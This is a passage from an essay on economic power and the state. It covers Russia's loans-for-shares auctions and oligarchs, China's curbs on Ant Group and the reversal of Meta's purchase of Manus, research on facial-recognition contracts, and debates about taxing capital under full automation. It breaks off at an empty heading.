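Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt but argues that the prices were less outrageous than they later seemed. Khodorkovsky said Yukos had $3 billion of debts when he bought into it, and gangsters controlled the sale of much of its oil. Many people also expected the Communists to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals. At the end of 1999 the stock market valued Yukos at $235 million, which made a 45% stake worth about $106 million, less than Menatep had paid. At October 1995 prices the stake was worth $290.5 million, so Menatep got a 45% discount. Treisman points out that governments selling state companies elsewhere have given average discounts of about 34%.

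That comparison makes the auctions look fairer than they were. Governments usually offer a discount to attract enough buyers, whereas the organisers of these auctions turned buyers away. Yukos's debts and its gangsters had already lowered its market price, so they don't explain why Menatep paid much less than that price. The danger that the Communists would cancel these particular deals might explain part of the difference.

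Treisman is more convincing on who gained most. The managers of LUKoil, who had run the company since Soviet times, bought a 5% stake for $342 million less than the stake's market value. Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Boris Berezovsky, who won control of Sibneft, got discounts totaling about $185 million.

### The bankers and the 1996 election

The timetable gave the lenders a reason to keep President Boris Yeltsin in power. They made their loans before the election but could sell the shares only after it, and they would probably have lost both the loans and the shares if the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, had won. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. The leading bankers backed Yeltsin's campaign, and Vladimir Gusinsky used his television network, NTV, to support it.

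Yeltsin may not have needed the auctions to win this support. Gusinsky backed him despite having won nothing in them, and every rich Russian had reason to fear the Communists. But in April 1996, after two senior officials talked openly about repaying the loans, the bankers called for cooperation between Yeltsin and the Communists and met Zyuganov. Treisman is unsure whether they meant to frighten the government.

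After Yeltsin won, the government could have repaid the $800 million and resold the shares for more. Instead it let the lenders keep the shares, and Potanin became a deputy prime minister. Treisman knows of no specific allegation of a payoff. He guesses that ministers were too worried about Yeltsin's failing heart to risk a fight with the bankers. If he is right, the bankers were already powerful enough to deter ministers from confronting them.

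### What firms gained by buying laws

Loans for shares benefited a few well-known men, so it doesn't show how often ordinary companies bought favourable rules. In late 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development interviewed managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries, including 550 in Russia. They selected firms at random, with quotas for size and ownership.

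In *Seize the state, seize the day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann defined state capture as paying officials for favourable laws or decrees. They used survey answers to separate it from administrative bribes, which only affect how officials apply existing rules, and from influence that firms have without paying.

Few managers will admit to buying a law, so one measure used firms' reports of whether such purchases, by anyone, had affected their business. On average across several kinds of purchase, about 32% of Russian firms reported an effect, compared with about 7% of Hungarian firms.

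Firms benefited from buying laws only in countries where the practice was common. There, these firms had more secure property and grew faster than other firms. The other firms had less secure property, and business as a whole grew more slowly than in countries with little state capture. Firms that paid administrative bribes got no clear benefit. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so part of the link between buying laws and growth may run the other way, because fast-growing firms have more money to spend on legislators.

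Hellman and colleagues also found that newer firms were the most likely to buy laws. Large firms from the Soviet period had inherited their connections and did not have to pay, and newcomers bought what they needed to compete with them. Competition thus gave firms a reason to capture the state. Hellman and Kaufmann write in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* that successful buyers tend to get barriers against competitors written into law, then use their influence to block any reform that would remove those barriers.

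### How much the oligarchs owned, and how well they ran it

In 1996 Berezovsky said that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that the revenues of their main industrial companies came to about 6% of GDP. Berezovsky's claim benefited the bankers, because officials were more helpful to men they believed to be all-powerful.

A few owners controlled much of Russian industry by 2003. In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) traced the ownership of about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors through more than 500 intermediate owners. They found that 22 business groups controlled 39% of these firms' sales and 42% of their jobs. The groups had 72% of sales in oil and 80% in aluminium, but only 1% in natural gas, which the state company Gazprom dominated. Ten groups or families owned 60% of the stock market by value, while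 in continental Europe the ten largest families owned less than 35% in every country studied.

Most of these owners had won nothing in the loans-for-shares auctions. Some had been Soviet managers, and others had built trading companies or banks and then bought factories in ordinary privatisations. The 39% figure applies only to a sample of large firms in large sectors, not to the whole economy. Braguinsky's *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* adds that a study of 22 groups at one date gives mostly a snapshot.

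Guriev and Rachinsky then measured how much each firm's output grew from 2001 to 2002, after allowing for changes in its workers and equipment. Compared with firms that had other private Russian owners, this growth was about 8 percentage points higher at oligarchs' firms and about 11 points higher at foreign-owned firms. But the oligarchs' firms had this advantage only in that year, and they had previously been less productive than other private firms.

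Oil production gives a longer comparison. Treisman, extending an analysis he first published with Andrei Shleifer in 2005, reports that output rose 62% between 1999 and 2003 at the companies sold to oligarchs, 46% at the two that went to their Soviet-era managers, and 15% at three state-owned companies. All benefited from the same oil prices, so these figures are better evidence than the oligarchs' soaring profits. Critics such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz had accused the oligarchs of stripping their companies' assets. Treisman replies that they mostly did this to companies they influenced but did not own, such as the airline Aeroflot, although he grants that they cheated small shareholders in their own companies until they had full control.

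This evidence suggests that the oligarchs were better managers than their reputation implies, but it doesn't show that their political influence was harmless. An owner can run an oil company well and still use its profits to get protection from the state.

### Whether the oligarchs' rivalry protected anyone

According to *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (Sonin, 2002), the oligarchs rarely fought before 1997 because each profited from a separate part of the economy. They began to clash when they all started buying companies in one another's industries.

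The best-known fight was over Svyazinvest, a state telephone company. In 1997 the government held an honest auction for a quarter of it, and Potanin won with a bid of about $1.9 billion. Gusinsky had expected to win, and he and Berezovsky then used their newspapers and television channels against the ministers responsible. They revealed that five members of the privatisation team had each received a $90,000 advance for chapters of a book. Yeltsin dismissed several of these officials, and their leader, Anatoly Chubais, lost his post as finance minister.

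The public gained something from this rivalry. The state received far more for a quarter of Svyazinvest than it had for all the loans-for-shares stakes, and Russians learned about payments they would not otherwise have heard of. Sonin notes that the oligarchs' investments in political television also improved the programmes. But the media owners had attacked the government for refusing to rig a sale, which gave later ministers reason to expect similar attacks if they held an honest auction.

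Economists often analyse such fights with a model by Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* rivals want a favour worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of all the money spent on trying. If every rival spends the amount that is best for them given what the others spend, the total is

V × (n − 1) / n.

Two oligarchs competing for a favour worth $100 million would spend a total of $50 million, and seven would spend about $86 million, so more competition leaves less profit for the oligarchs as a group. Whether the public benefits depends on where the money goes. A high bid in an honest auction goes to the treasury, but money spent on lawyers, bribes, security guards and hostile news stories doesn't.

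The oligarchs' opposing business interests did not reliably help consumers either. Steel exporters wanted Russia to join the World Trade Organization, while carmakers opposed it because Russia would have had to lower its duties on imported cars. Although the government called membership a priority in 2000, the carmakers still won high tariffs on used foreign cars. Guriev and Rachinsky estimate that these tariffs were worth $2,000 to $4,000 for each Russian car, when Russian cars cost $4,000 to $8,000.

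*Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) explains why the oligarchs might have preferred a state too weak to stop their fights. In its model, oligarchs choose between a weak dictator, whom any one of them can overthrow, and a strong dictator, whom they can remove only by acting together. Only a strong dictator can stop them from wasting money on the struggle for favours, but he may also seize the property of one oligarch at a time. So the oligarchs may choose the weak dictator even though they would all be better off without the struggle.

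### Why the rich might not want secure property

One might expect the owners of valuable property to demand honest courts. Sonin's 2002 model, which he based on the Russian oligarchs, shows why they might not. People in the model divide their wealth between spending now, productive investment and private protection, which can mean guards, lawyers or a friendly official. Protection also works as a weapon, because a person with more of it can take other people's property. If someone invests *k* in production and *h* in protection, the capital they end up with is

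k × h^θ × g,

where *g* is a scaling factor that keeps total productive capital unchanged, so that one person's gain is another's loss. The number θ measures how badly the state protects property. If θ is zero, the courts work perfectly and nobody spends anything on protection.

In a simplified example, one oligarch has $100 million and 99 other people have $1 million each. Everyone values spending now as much as having capital later. Each person does best by investing 1 / (2 + θ) of their wealth in production and θ / (2 + θ) in protection.

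| | Perfect courts (θ = 0) | Weak courts (θ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on private protection | $0 | $39.8 million |
| Total productive capital | $99.5 million | $79.6 million |
| The oligarch's part of it | $50.0 million | $72.4 million |
| Everyone else's part of it | $49.5 million | $7.2 million |

Weak courts reduce the country's productive capital by a fifth but increase the oligarch's by 45%. The oligarch gains overall, even after cutting present spending from $50 million to $40 million to pay for protection. A moderately rich person would not gain, because they would lose more to the oligarch than they could take from people poorer than themselves.

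Sonin then lets people choose θ through politics. If the rich have enough extra political weight, the country can get stuck with weak courts, high inequality and slow growth. Oil and other natural resources make this worse, because the same guards and friendly officials also help win a share of the resource wealth.

The model does not include foreign countries, so the oligarch has to keep everything at home and guard it against other oligarchs. A foreign haven reduces what he spends on protection. An owner with a Swiss bank account can profit from weak courts in Russia and store the profits under strong ones. Movable wealth can force rulers to govern better, as Montesquieu hoped, only if its owners want better government. Oligarchs who profit from bad government have no reason to threaten to leave unless it improves.

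Foreign havens might also have a good effect. Owners don't need guards in Moscow to protect money they already hold abroad, so they may build up less of the private power that threatens other people. Owners who hope to sell shares to foreigners also have to make their companies look trustworthy. After years of driving out small shareholders, Yukos adopted international accounting standards and appointed independent directors. These changes helped its remaining investors, but not people outside the company who needed honest courts.

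The oligarchs' lobbying gives some support to both views. In 2000 they took over Russia's main business association, and Guriev and Rachinsky report that it pressed for lower taxes, competent courts and less bureaucracy. It was most successful on taxes, land reform and the freedom to move money in and out of Russia. It pushed much less hard for a strong competition authority, which would have helped newcomers. By then the oligarchs were also losing influence over the Kremlin, and Sonin quotes Stiglitz's view that they demanded the rule of law only as their special influence declined.

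### Putin and the three oligarchs

Berezovsky had helped Vladimir Putin become president, but Putin campaigned in 2000 on a promise to treat the oligarchs like other businessmen. On July 28, 2000, he offered to leave the leading oligarchs' property alone if they paid their taxes and didn't use their political power against him. At a meeting that month, he told business leaders "you have yourselves formed this very state", and said they shouldn't complain about it.

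Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000, after his television channel NTV had criticised Putin and the war in Chechnya. In July he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, prosecutors dropped the charges, and he went to Spain. Gazprom took control of NTV the following April. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the authorities had used his detention to force the sale.

Berezovsky left Russia later in 2000 and gave up his stake in ORT, the other main television channel. Afterwards he sued his former partner Roman Abramovich in London, claiming Abramovich had intimidated him into selling his share of Sibneft too cheaply. In 2012 the judge ruled that Berezovsky had never owned a share and that Abramovich had been paying him for political protection. This was the kind of private protection in Sonin's model. It depended on Berezovsky's influence in the Kremlin, which he could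 not take with him to London.

Khodorkovsky stayed in Russia. In February 2003 he criticised government corruption to Putin's face, and he financed opposition parties. Guriev and Rachinsky suggest he may have thought the bargain allowed this as long as he did not challenge Putin himself. Police arrested him in October 2003, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. The state also demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos. In December 2004 it auctioned the company's main production business to an unknown front company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. The state thus regained much of what Menatep had won in a rigged auction in 1995.

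Gusinsky and Berezovsky avoided prison by leaving Russia, but a television network's licence and audience cannot be moved abroad, and neither can oil fields. Sergey Brin could move his affairs out of California and still own his part of Google, because courts there protect an absent owner's shares. A Russian oligarch who left had to rely on Russian courts to protect his property, and Sonin says the oligarchs had kept those courts weak. Capital mobility therefore protected the oligarchs themselves and the money they had already sent abroad, but not the companies that money came from.

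Public opinion made the seizures easier. In a July 2003 poll, 88% of Russians said that all large fortunes were illegal in origin, and 77% wanted the government to reconsider privatisation in whole or in part. Few people defended the oligarchs when Putin turned on them, because of how they had acquired their companies. The other oligarchs had also seen what happened to those who opposed Putin, and could gain more from his favour than from helping a rival.

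Guriev and Rachinsky concluded in 2005 that the oligarchs no longer had any political influence, and that bargaining power had passed to officials who were as corrupt as before. They describe how oligarchs financed the renovation of a palace near St Petersburg with "voluntary" gifts of $10 million each. The renovation cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do the work for $56 million. Oligarchs still funded politics, but they had much less choice about whom to fund. In 2003 Putin's party, United Russia, raised $150 million from them, about ten times as much as the pro-business opposition parties.

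The main part of Yukos went whole to a company the Russian president controlled, whereas the break-up of Standard Oil had divided that company among 34 managements and left its shareholders with their wealth. Logvinenko (2018) describes Putin's Russia as a particularly stark example of autocracy and official theft coexisting with open financial markets. Abramovich, who had stayed on good terms with the Kremlin, sold control of Sibneft to Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion. The sale passed the oil fields to the state and left him free to take the money anywhere.

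## China's control of technology owners: Ant Group and Manus

Roman Abramovich could take the money from Sibneft abroad because Putin's Russia let capital move freely. The Chinese government lets its citizens convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency without special permission, and it can stop an owner from selling a company to foreigners or leaving the country. In 2020 it halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. In 2026 it made Meta give up Manus, an AI start-up that had already moved to Singapore.

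### Why regulators stopped Ant's share sale

Ant grew out of Alipay, the payment service of the online retailer Alibaba. By 2020, more than a billion people used Alipay. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, controlled Ant. The company planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020, and raise at least $34 billion at a valuation of about $313 billion.

On October 24 Ma spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai attended by senior officials. He said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent only against collateral, and he compared the international rules on bank capital to a club for old people. On November 2 four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, and Ant halted the Hong Kong part too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision himself.

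The regulators had good reason to worry about Ant's lending. By June 2020 Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans to consumers and small businesses but had supplied only about 2% of the money. Banks and other investors supplied the rest and would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. If that had applied to all of Ant's loans, the amount it had to fund would have risen from about 43 billion yuan to 645 billion, nearly three times what the share sale was going to raise.

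These worries don't explain the timing, since the securities regulator had approved the Shanghai listing less than two weeks before the suspension. The usual explanation is Ma's speech, but the *Journal* later reported another, that officials had found politically connected people among Ant's hidden investors. One of these investors was Boyu Capital, a firm co-founded by a grandson of former president Jiang Zemin. If that mattered, Xi may have been restraining a rival part of the political elite as well as Ma.

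### What Alibaba and Ant gave up

In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for punishing merchants who also sold on competing sites. Merchants and smaller competitors gained from the regulator's action. Two days later, financial regulators ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ant moved its consumer loans into a separate company with more capital, and a firm owned by the city of Hangzhou took a 10% stake in it.

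Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when new voting arrangements cut his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. In July regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan ($984 million). Ant then offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of the 2020 figure. Ma had been able to leave China, and the *Financial Times* reported in late 2022 that he had been living in Tokyo for months. But he could not take Ant with him, because its licences and customers were in China, just as Gusinsky could not take NTV to Spain.

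Raising money abroad also gave companies little protection. The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York in June 2021. Two days after the shares began trading, China's internet regulator announced an investigation, and it soon made Chinese app stores remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

The government also acquired small shareholdings with special rights, often called golden shares. In 2020 a state-backed company paid 10.7 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 1% of a main operating company of the social network Weibo. The stake let it appoint a director and veto some decisions about content and future financing. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sold a similar 1% stake in its main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and Alibaba did the same with a media subsidiary in January 2023. With 1%, the Chinese government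 gained something like the control American founders get from shares with extra votes. The stakes probably added less to its power than this suggests, because it could already shut down any of these companies. They mainly let officials influence routine decisions without a public confrontation.

### What the campaign cost investors

Alibaba's New York shares closed at a record of about $317 in October 2020 and at about $63 two years later. The company's market value fell by nearly $700 billion, almost 250 times the fine. The campaign can't explain all of that fall, since Alibaba was also losing customers to newer competitors, China was in and out of Covid lockdowns, and technology shares fell around the world in 2022.

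A narrower measure counts only the falls in share price on days of unexpected announcements. Alibaba's shares fell 8% on the day Ant's listing was suspended and 13% on December 24, 2020, when the competition regulator announced its investigation. Together, the falls took about $160 billion off Alibaba's value. This measure leaves out the effect of anything investors learned gradually, so the true cost was probably higher.

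Venture capital investment in China rose from about $87 billion in 2020 to a record of about $131 billion in 2021, according to the data firm Preqin, as investors turned from internet companies to chips and other industries the government favoured. It fell steeply in 2022, but lockdowns and rising American interest rates would have reduced it anyway. At first, then, the campaign seems to have changed where investors put their money more than how much they invested.

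### Did the government retreat because it needed private companies?

In March 2022 Liu He, the vice-premier in charge of the economy, promised to finish the campaign soon, and an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong rose 22% that day. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said the work on the companies' financial businesses was basically complete. Xi invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, and two months later China's legislature passed a law to promote private business.

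Some people conclude that the government had discovered how much it depended on private companies. By the government's own usual figures, they supply more than half of China's tax revenue and 80% of its urban jobs. By the middle of 2023, more than a fifth of the urban youth labour force was unemployed. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation swings between neglect and overreaction. Officials leave an industry alone until the top leadership takes an interest, then compete to look strict, and ease off once the economic damage becomes obvious. That damage works much like Lindblom's automatic penalty for unwelcome policy.

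I think this view is right about the industry but wrong about its owners. The government stopped imposing new penalties, but it kept its 1% stakes and did not give Ma back his votes, and Ant had still not listed its shares when he met Xi. The government needed private technology companies, but it did not need Ma in charge of one. Merchants and competitors gained, but most of the power he lost went to officials whom Chinese courts, newspapers and voters could not restrain.

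### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. The legal publisher Chambers traces Manus to Beijing Butterfly Effect, a company that Xiao Hong and colleagues started in April 2022. A Singapore company with the same name followed in about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025, and the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that spring. Chinese state media celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny.

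That summer Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company laid off China-based employees during the move. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and revenue of more than $100 million a year. On December 29, 2025, it announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

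Manus had left China about as completely as a company can. It had moved its legal home, headquarters and core engineers out of the country, and its buyer was American. But Chinese engineers had developed the early product in Beijing, and as of early 2025 Xiao still owned 28% of the Beijing company. The founders were also Chinese citizens who still travelled to China.

### How China undid the sale

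China's commerce ministry announced a review on January 8, 2026. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* says the *Financial Times* had reported that officials were assessing whether Butterfly Effect had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. In March, China's economic planning agency summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that officials then told the two men they could travel within China but not leave it. Chambers notes that the *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance rather than a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

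On April 27 the agency's security review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. O'Melveny writes that this was the first time China had used its 2021 rules on foreign investment to unwind a completed deal. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

The legal argument depends on treating a sale between an American and a Singaporean company as an investment in China. Chambers reconstructs this argument from the published rules. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that foreigners make "directly or indirectly". The 2021 rules let the government review an investment that gives a foreigner control of a business in an important field, such as key technologies or internet services. If the government finds a threat to national security, it can order the parties to undo the investment. The decision referred to the Manus "project" rather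 than a company, which suggests that officials treated the software, its development in Beijing and the move to Singapore as one continuous Chinese business.

Using this law also made the decision hard to challenge. O'Melveny points out that export controls and data rules would not have let the government reverse a change of ownership, and that a competition case would have required evidence and published reasons. A security review required neither, and Chinese law allows no appeal against the result. The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks officials wanted to keep the technology, data and engineers out of American hands and to discourage others from escaping review through Singapore. That is plausible, but nobody outside the government can check it because no reasons were published.

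The United States has used similar powers against a Chinese company. It forced ByteDance to reduce its holding in TikTok's American business to just under 20%, in a joint venture set up in January 2026. But Congress published its reasons, and ByteDance, unlike Manus, could argue its case in court, up to the Supreme Court, much as Anthropic could sue the Pentagon.

A Chinese order does not bind Meta in California, so the Chinese government needed practical leverage. Manus's founders were in Beijing, and several of its early investors were Chinese. Meta also had revenue to protect from advertisers based in China, who provided about $18 billion in 2024, roughly nine times the price of Manus. Meta hasn't said that this revenue influenced its decision, but it would have been a good reason to comply.

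### Where Manus stands now

In June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for the $2 billion Meta had paid (The Business Times, 2026, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*). In August, Manus said it would delete some data that users had generated since the sale. The reversal was probably incomplete, because deleting data can't remove what Meta's engineers learned while they had access to the technology.

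Manus resumed independent operation on September 1 with its three founders still in charge. On October 8 it announced more than $500 million of new investment, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). One of the two lead investors was Boyu Capital, which the *Journal* had named among Ant's hidden investors. 智东西's *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investment would value Manus's parent at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. Annual revenue had reportedly risen to about $500 million by June.

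The company is also moving some work back to China. 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026) reports that it was building a product team for China, working with Chinese model developers and hiring for 17 jobs in Beijing. It has considered incorporating a joint venture in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong, though not before 2027.

*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that AI companies may still go abroad. Manus's release of a new version for overseas customers in September partly supports this claim. Its owners did not obviously lose money, but they lost the choice of whom to sell to, and with it the chance to put the company permanently beyond the Chinese government's reach.

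The Manus case may make leaving China look harder than it is. HeyGen, an AI video company founded in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles in its early years without a comparable public dispute. The government is more likely to notice a company that state media have already praised.

### Stopping people as well as companies

Since the sale of Manus, the government has also tightened its control over the people who could build the next such company. New rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 let officials stop people from leaving China if they suspect them of endangering Chinese industry by illegally exporting or trading technology, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips abroad. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада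 Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that leading engineers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since early in the year.

Bloomberg also suggested that ambitious people might respond by leaving China at the start of their careers. An example shows when that would make sense. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of success if it begins in China, where engineers are cheaper, and an 8% chance abroad. If it succeeds, it is worth $2 billion to a foreign buyer and $1 billion to a Chinese one.

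| Founder's plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Start in China, then sell to a foreign buyer | $200 million |
| Start abroad, then sell to a foreign buyer | $160 million |
| Start in China, then sell to a Chinese buyer | $100 million |

Before the Manus decision, a founder would have chosen the first plan. If the government blocks that plan, the best choice is to leave at the beginning, and China loses the company before anyone knows whether it is worth keeping. Leaving at the beginning is no longer the best choice if Chinese investors will pay as much as foreign ones, as they seem to have done for Manus. Exit controls therefore harm China least when it has plenty of domestic capital, and the government can keep people more easily if it also lets them get rich at home.

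### When an AI company and an autocratic government help each other

Ant and Manus had interests that conflicted with the government's, but many other Chinese AI companies sell the government technology it wants. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines this relationship through companies that sell facial recognition, which police can use to identify people in a crowd.

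They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They matched these by place and date with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local police bought significantly more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

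Police might have been about to buy cameras anyway, so the economists also used the weather, which affects how much people protest but has no obvious connection with a police department's purchasing plans. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases. To check whether the technology worked, the economists looked at weather that usually brought people onto the streets. It led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more of the technology.

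The companies gained too, producing about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than they had before. The increase included products for commercial customers as well as for the police, and the companies became more likely to export. This is probably in part because police contracts give developers access to large amounts of video, which they can use to train systems for other customers. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to AI companies without contracts, so the winners don't seem to have grown simply by taking business from the others.

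The evidence that facial recognition reduces protest is weaker than the evidence about purchases. GDELT depends on news reports, and a local government that invests in surveillance may also get better at keeping protests out of the news. Some purchases are presumably secret. The study also ends before chatbots arrived, and an AI model for office work is less directly useful to the police than facial recognition.

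Still, the results show how an autocratic government can strengthen AI owners and itself at the same time. A company that grows through police contracts has little reason to move abroad, and the government has little reason to punish it. People who might have protested lose out, and they have neither a share in the company nor a vote that could remove the government.

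## Whether either check would survive full automation

In all seven cases, owners and governments still needed human workers. Sergey Brin could leave California, but Google's engineers stayed and kept paying tax there. The Chinese government relied on private companies for most urban jobs. Under full automation, when AI and robots can do essentially all work, owners could manage without employees, and governments could manage without taxes on wages.

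In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, unless governments all over the world taxed capital heavily. They also expect taxes on capital to be harder to collect than they are now. They don't predict when full automation will come.

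### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

The essay's title refers to a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. A carpenter with two hammers gains little from a third. If the rich keep buying hammers, the return on each falls, employers compete for carpenters, and wages rise.

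Capital and labour are substitutes if one can easily replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, then in the standard model the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(K / L)^(1 − 1/σ).

The table shows how the share of income going to owners of capital changes as they accumulate more capital, starting from 40%.

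| σ | Capital's share after capital per worker doubles once | After it doubles ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 25% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 49% | 96% |

Capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries, because inventions kept letting each worker use more equipment. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy.

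If robots could use the hammers themselves and build more robots, σ would rise above 1. Extra saving by owners would then no longer do much to reduce their own returns or raise wages. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a paper in which the economists Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines can do everything.

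### Why capital would move more easily

Capital is already more mobile than people, since most owners care more about where they live than about where they invest. Trammell and Patel give three reasons why full automation would make capital even more mobile. Owners could relocate it faster by redirecting new investment, because they would have more to invest each year and old equipment would become obsolete sooner. Factories could operate anywhere, because they would not need skilled workers nearby. Owners might also be able to put productive equipment in international waters or in space, outside any country's territory. The third reason is the weakest for now, since the country that registers a ship or satellite keeps legal authority over it.

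An example shows how much the rate of return matters. Suppose an investor has the same amount of capital, K, in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax rate. The investor leaves the existing equipment where it is but reinvests all returns from both countries in the lower-tax one. If the yearly return is r, the total after t years is 2K(1 + r)^t, of which K is still in the higher-tax country. The lower-tax country has twice as much as the other when the total reaches 3K, which happens when

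(1 + r)^t = 1.5.

This takes about eight years if the return is 5%, and about seven months if it is 100%. Trammell and Patel give longer times, "around a decade" and "by the end of one year". They don't show their calculation, but their figures fit an investor who reinvests returns only at the end of each year. The lower-tax country would then pass the threshold at the end of the ninth year if the return is 5%, and would have three times as much as the other country after one year if it is 100%.

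The example also assumes that equipment never wears out. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, depreciate by 30% a year. If the investor replaces worn-out equipment only in the lower-tax country, the higher-tax country's stock shrinks while the other's grows. The table shows how long the lower-tax country takes to get twice as much capital, with r now measured after replacement costs.

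| Yearly return | No depreciation | 30% depreciation a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 1 year |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

AI chips, then, already have most of this mobility. An investor earning only 5% could move the balance of computing power from one country to another within a year. Full automation would make a much bigger difference to longer-lasting capital, such as factories.

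Greater mobility lowers the tax rate that raises the most revenue. Under the formula given earlier, that rate is 33% if *e*, the measure of how readily the tax base disappears, is 2, and 10% if *e* is 9. Evidence that few rich people move to avoid tax does little to ease this concern, because owners can invest elsewhere without moving.

Governments could agree on a common tax, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make such agreements harder to enforce. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few workers, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to their own economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. A haven full of robots could become richer, and perhaps better armed, than the countries trying to punish it.

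### Sites, power and chips

Much AI capital can go only to certain places, whereas in these arguments new investment can go anywhere. A data centre needs a site, a large supply of electricity and advanced chips, and governments control all three through planning rules, power grids and export licences. Trammell and Patel mention that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, which suggests that energy still limits where AI capital can go.

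Rapid obsolescence lets owners shift their capital quickly, but it also gives governments some leverage, because a tax haven has to keep importing chips. If the United States and its allies cut off the supply, and the haven's chips lost 30% of their value each year, about a third of the original value would remain after three years. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers extending the existing export controls on AI chips so that democracies outgrow authoritarian countries. Chip-making countries could use the same controls to enforce a minimum tax by refusing export licences to any country that undercut it.

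Only a few governments could do this, because few countries make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. That would make it harder for one government to control everyone's AI, but unless the governments agreed on taxes, it would also give owners more of them to play off against each other.

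The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that powerful states can impose capital controls and force weaker countries to cooperate, so a worldwide wealth tax would be quite practical if the main powers wanted one. I think this is right about the early years of automation, when chips are scarce and come from a few factories. It becomes less certain once robots can build chip factories and power stations in any country that invites them. If governments did stop capital from leaving, its owners would have more reason to influence them, as Hirschman's reasoning implies.

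### Would wages really disappear?

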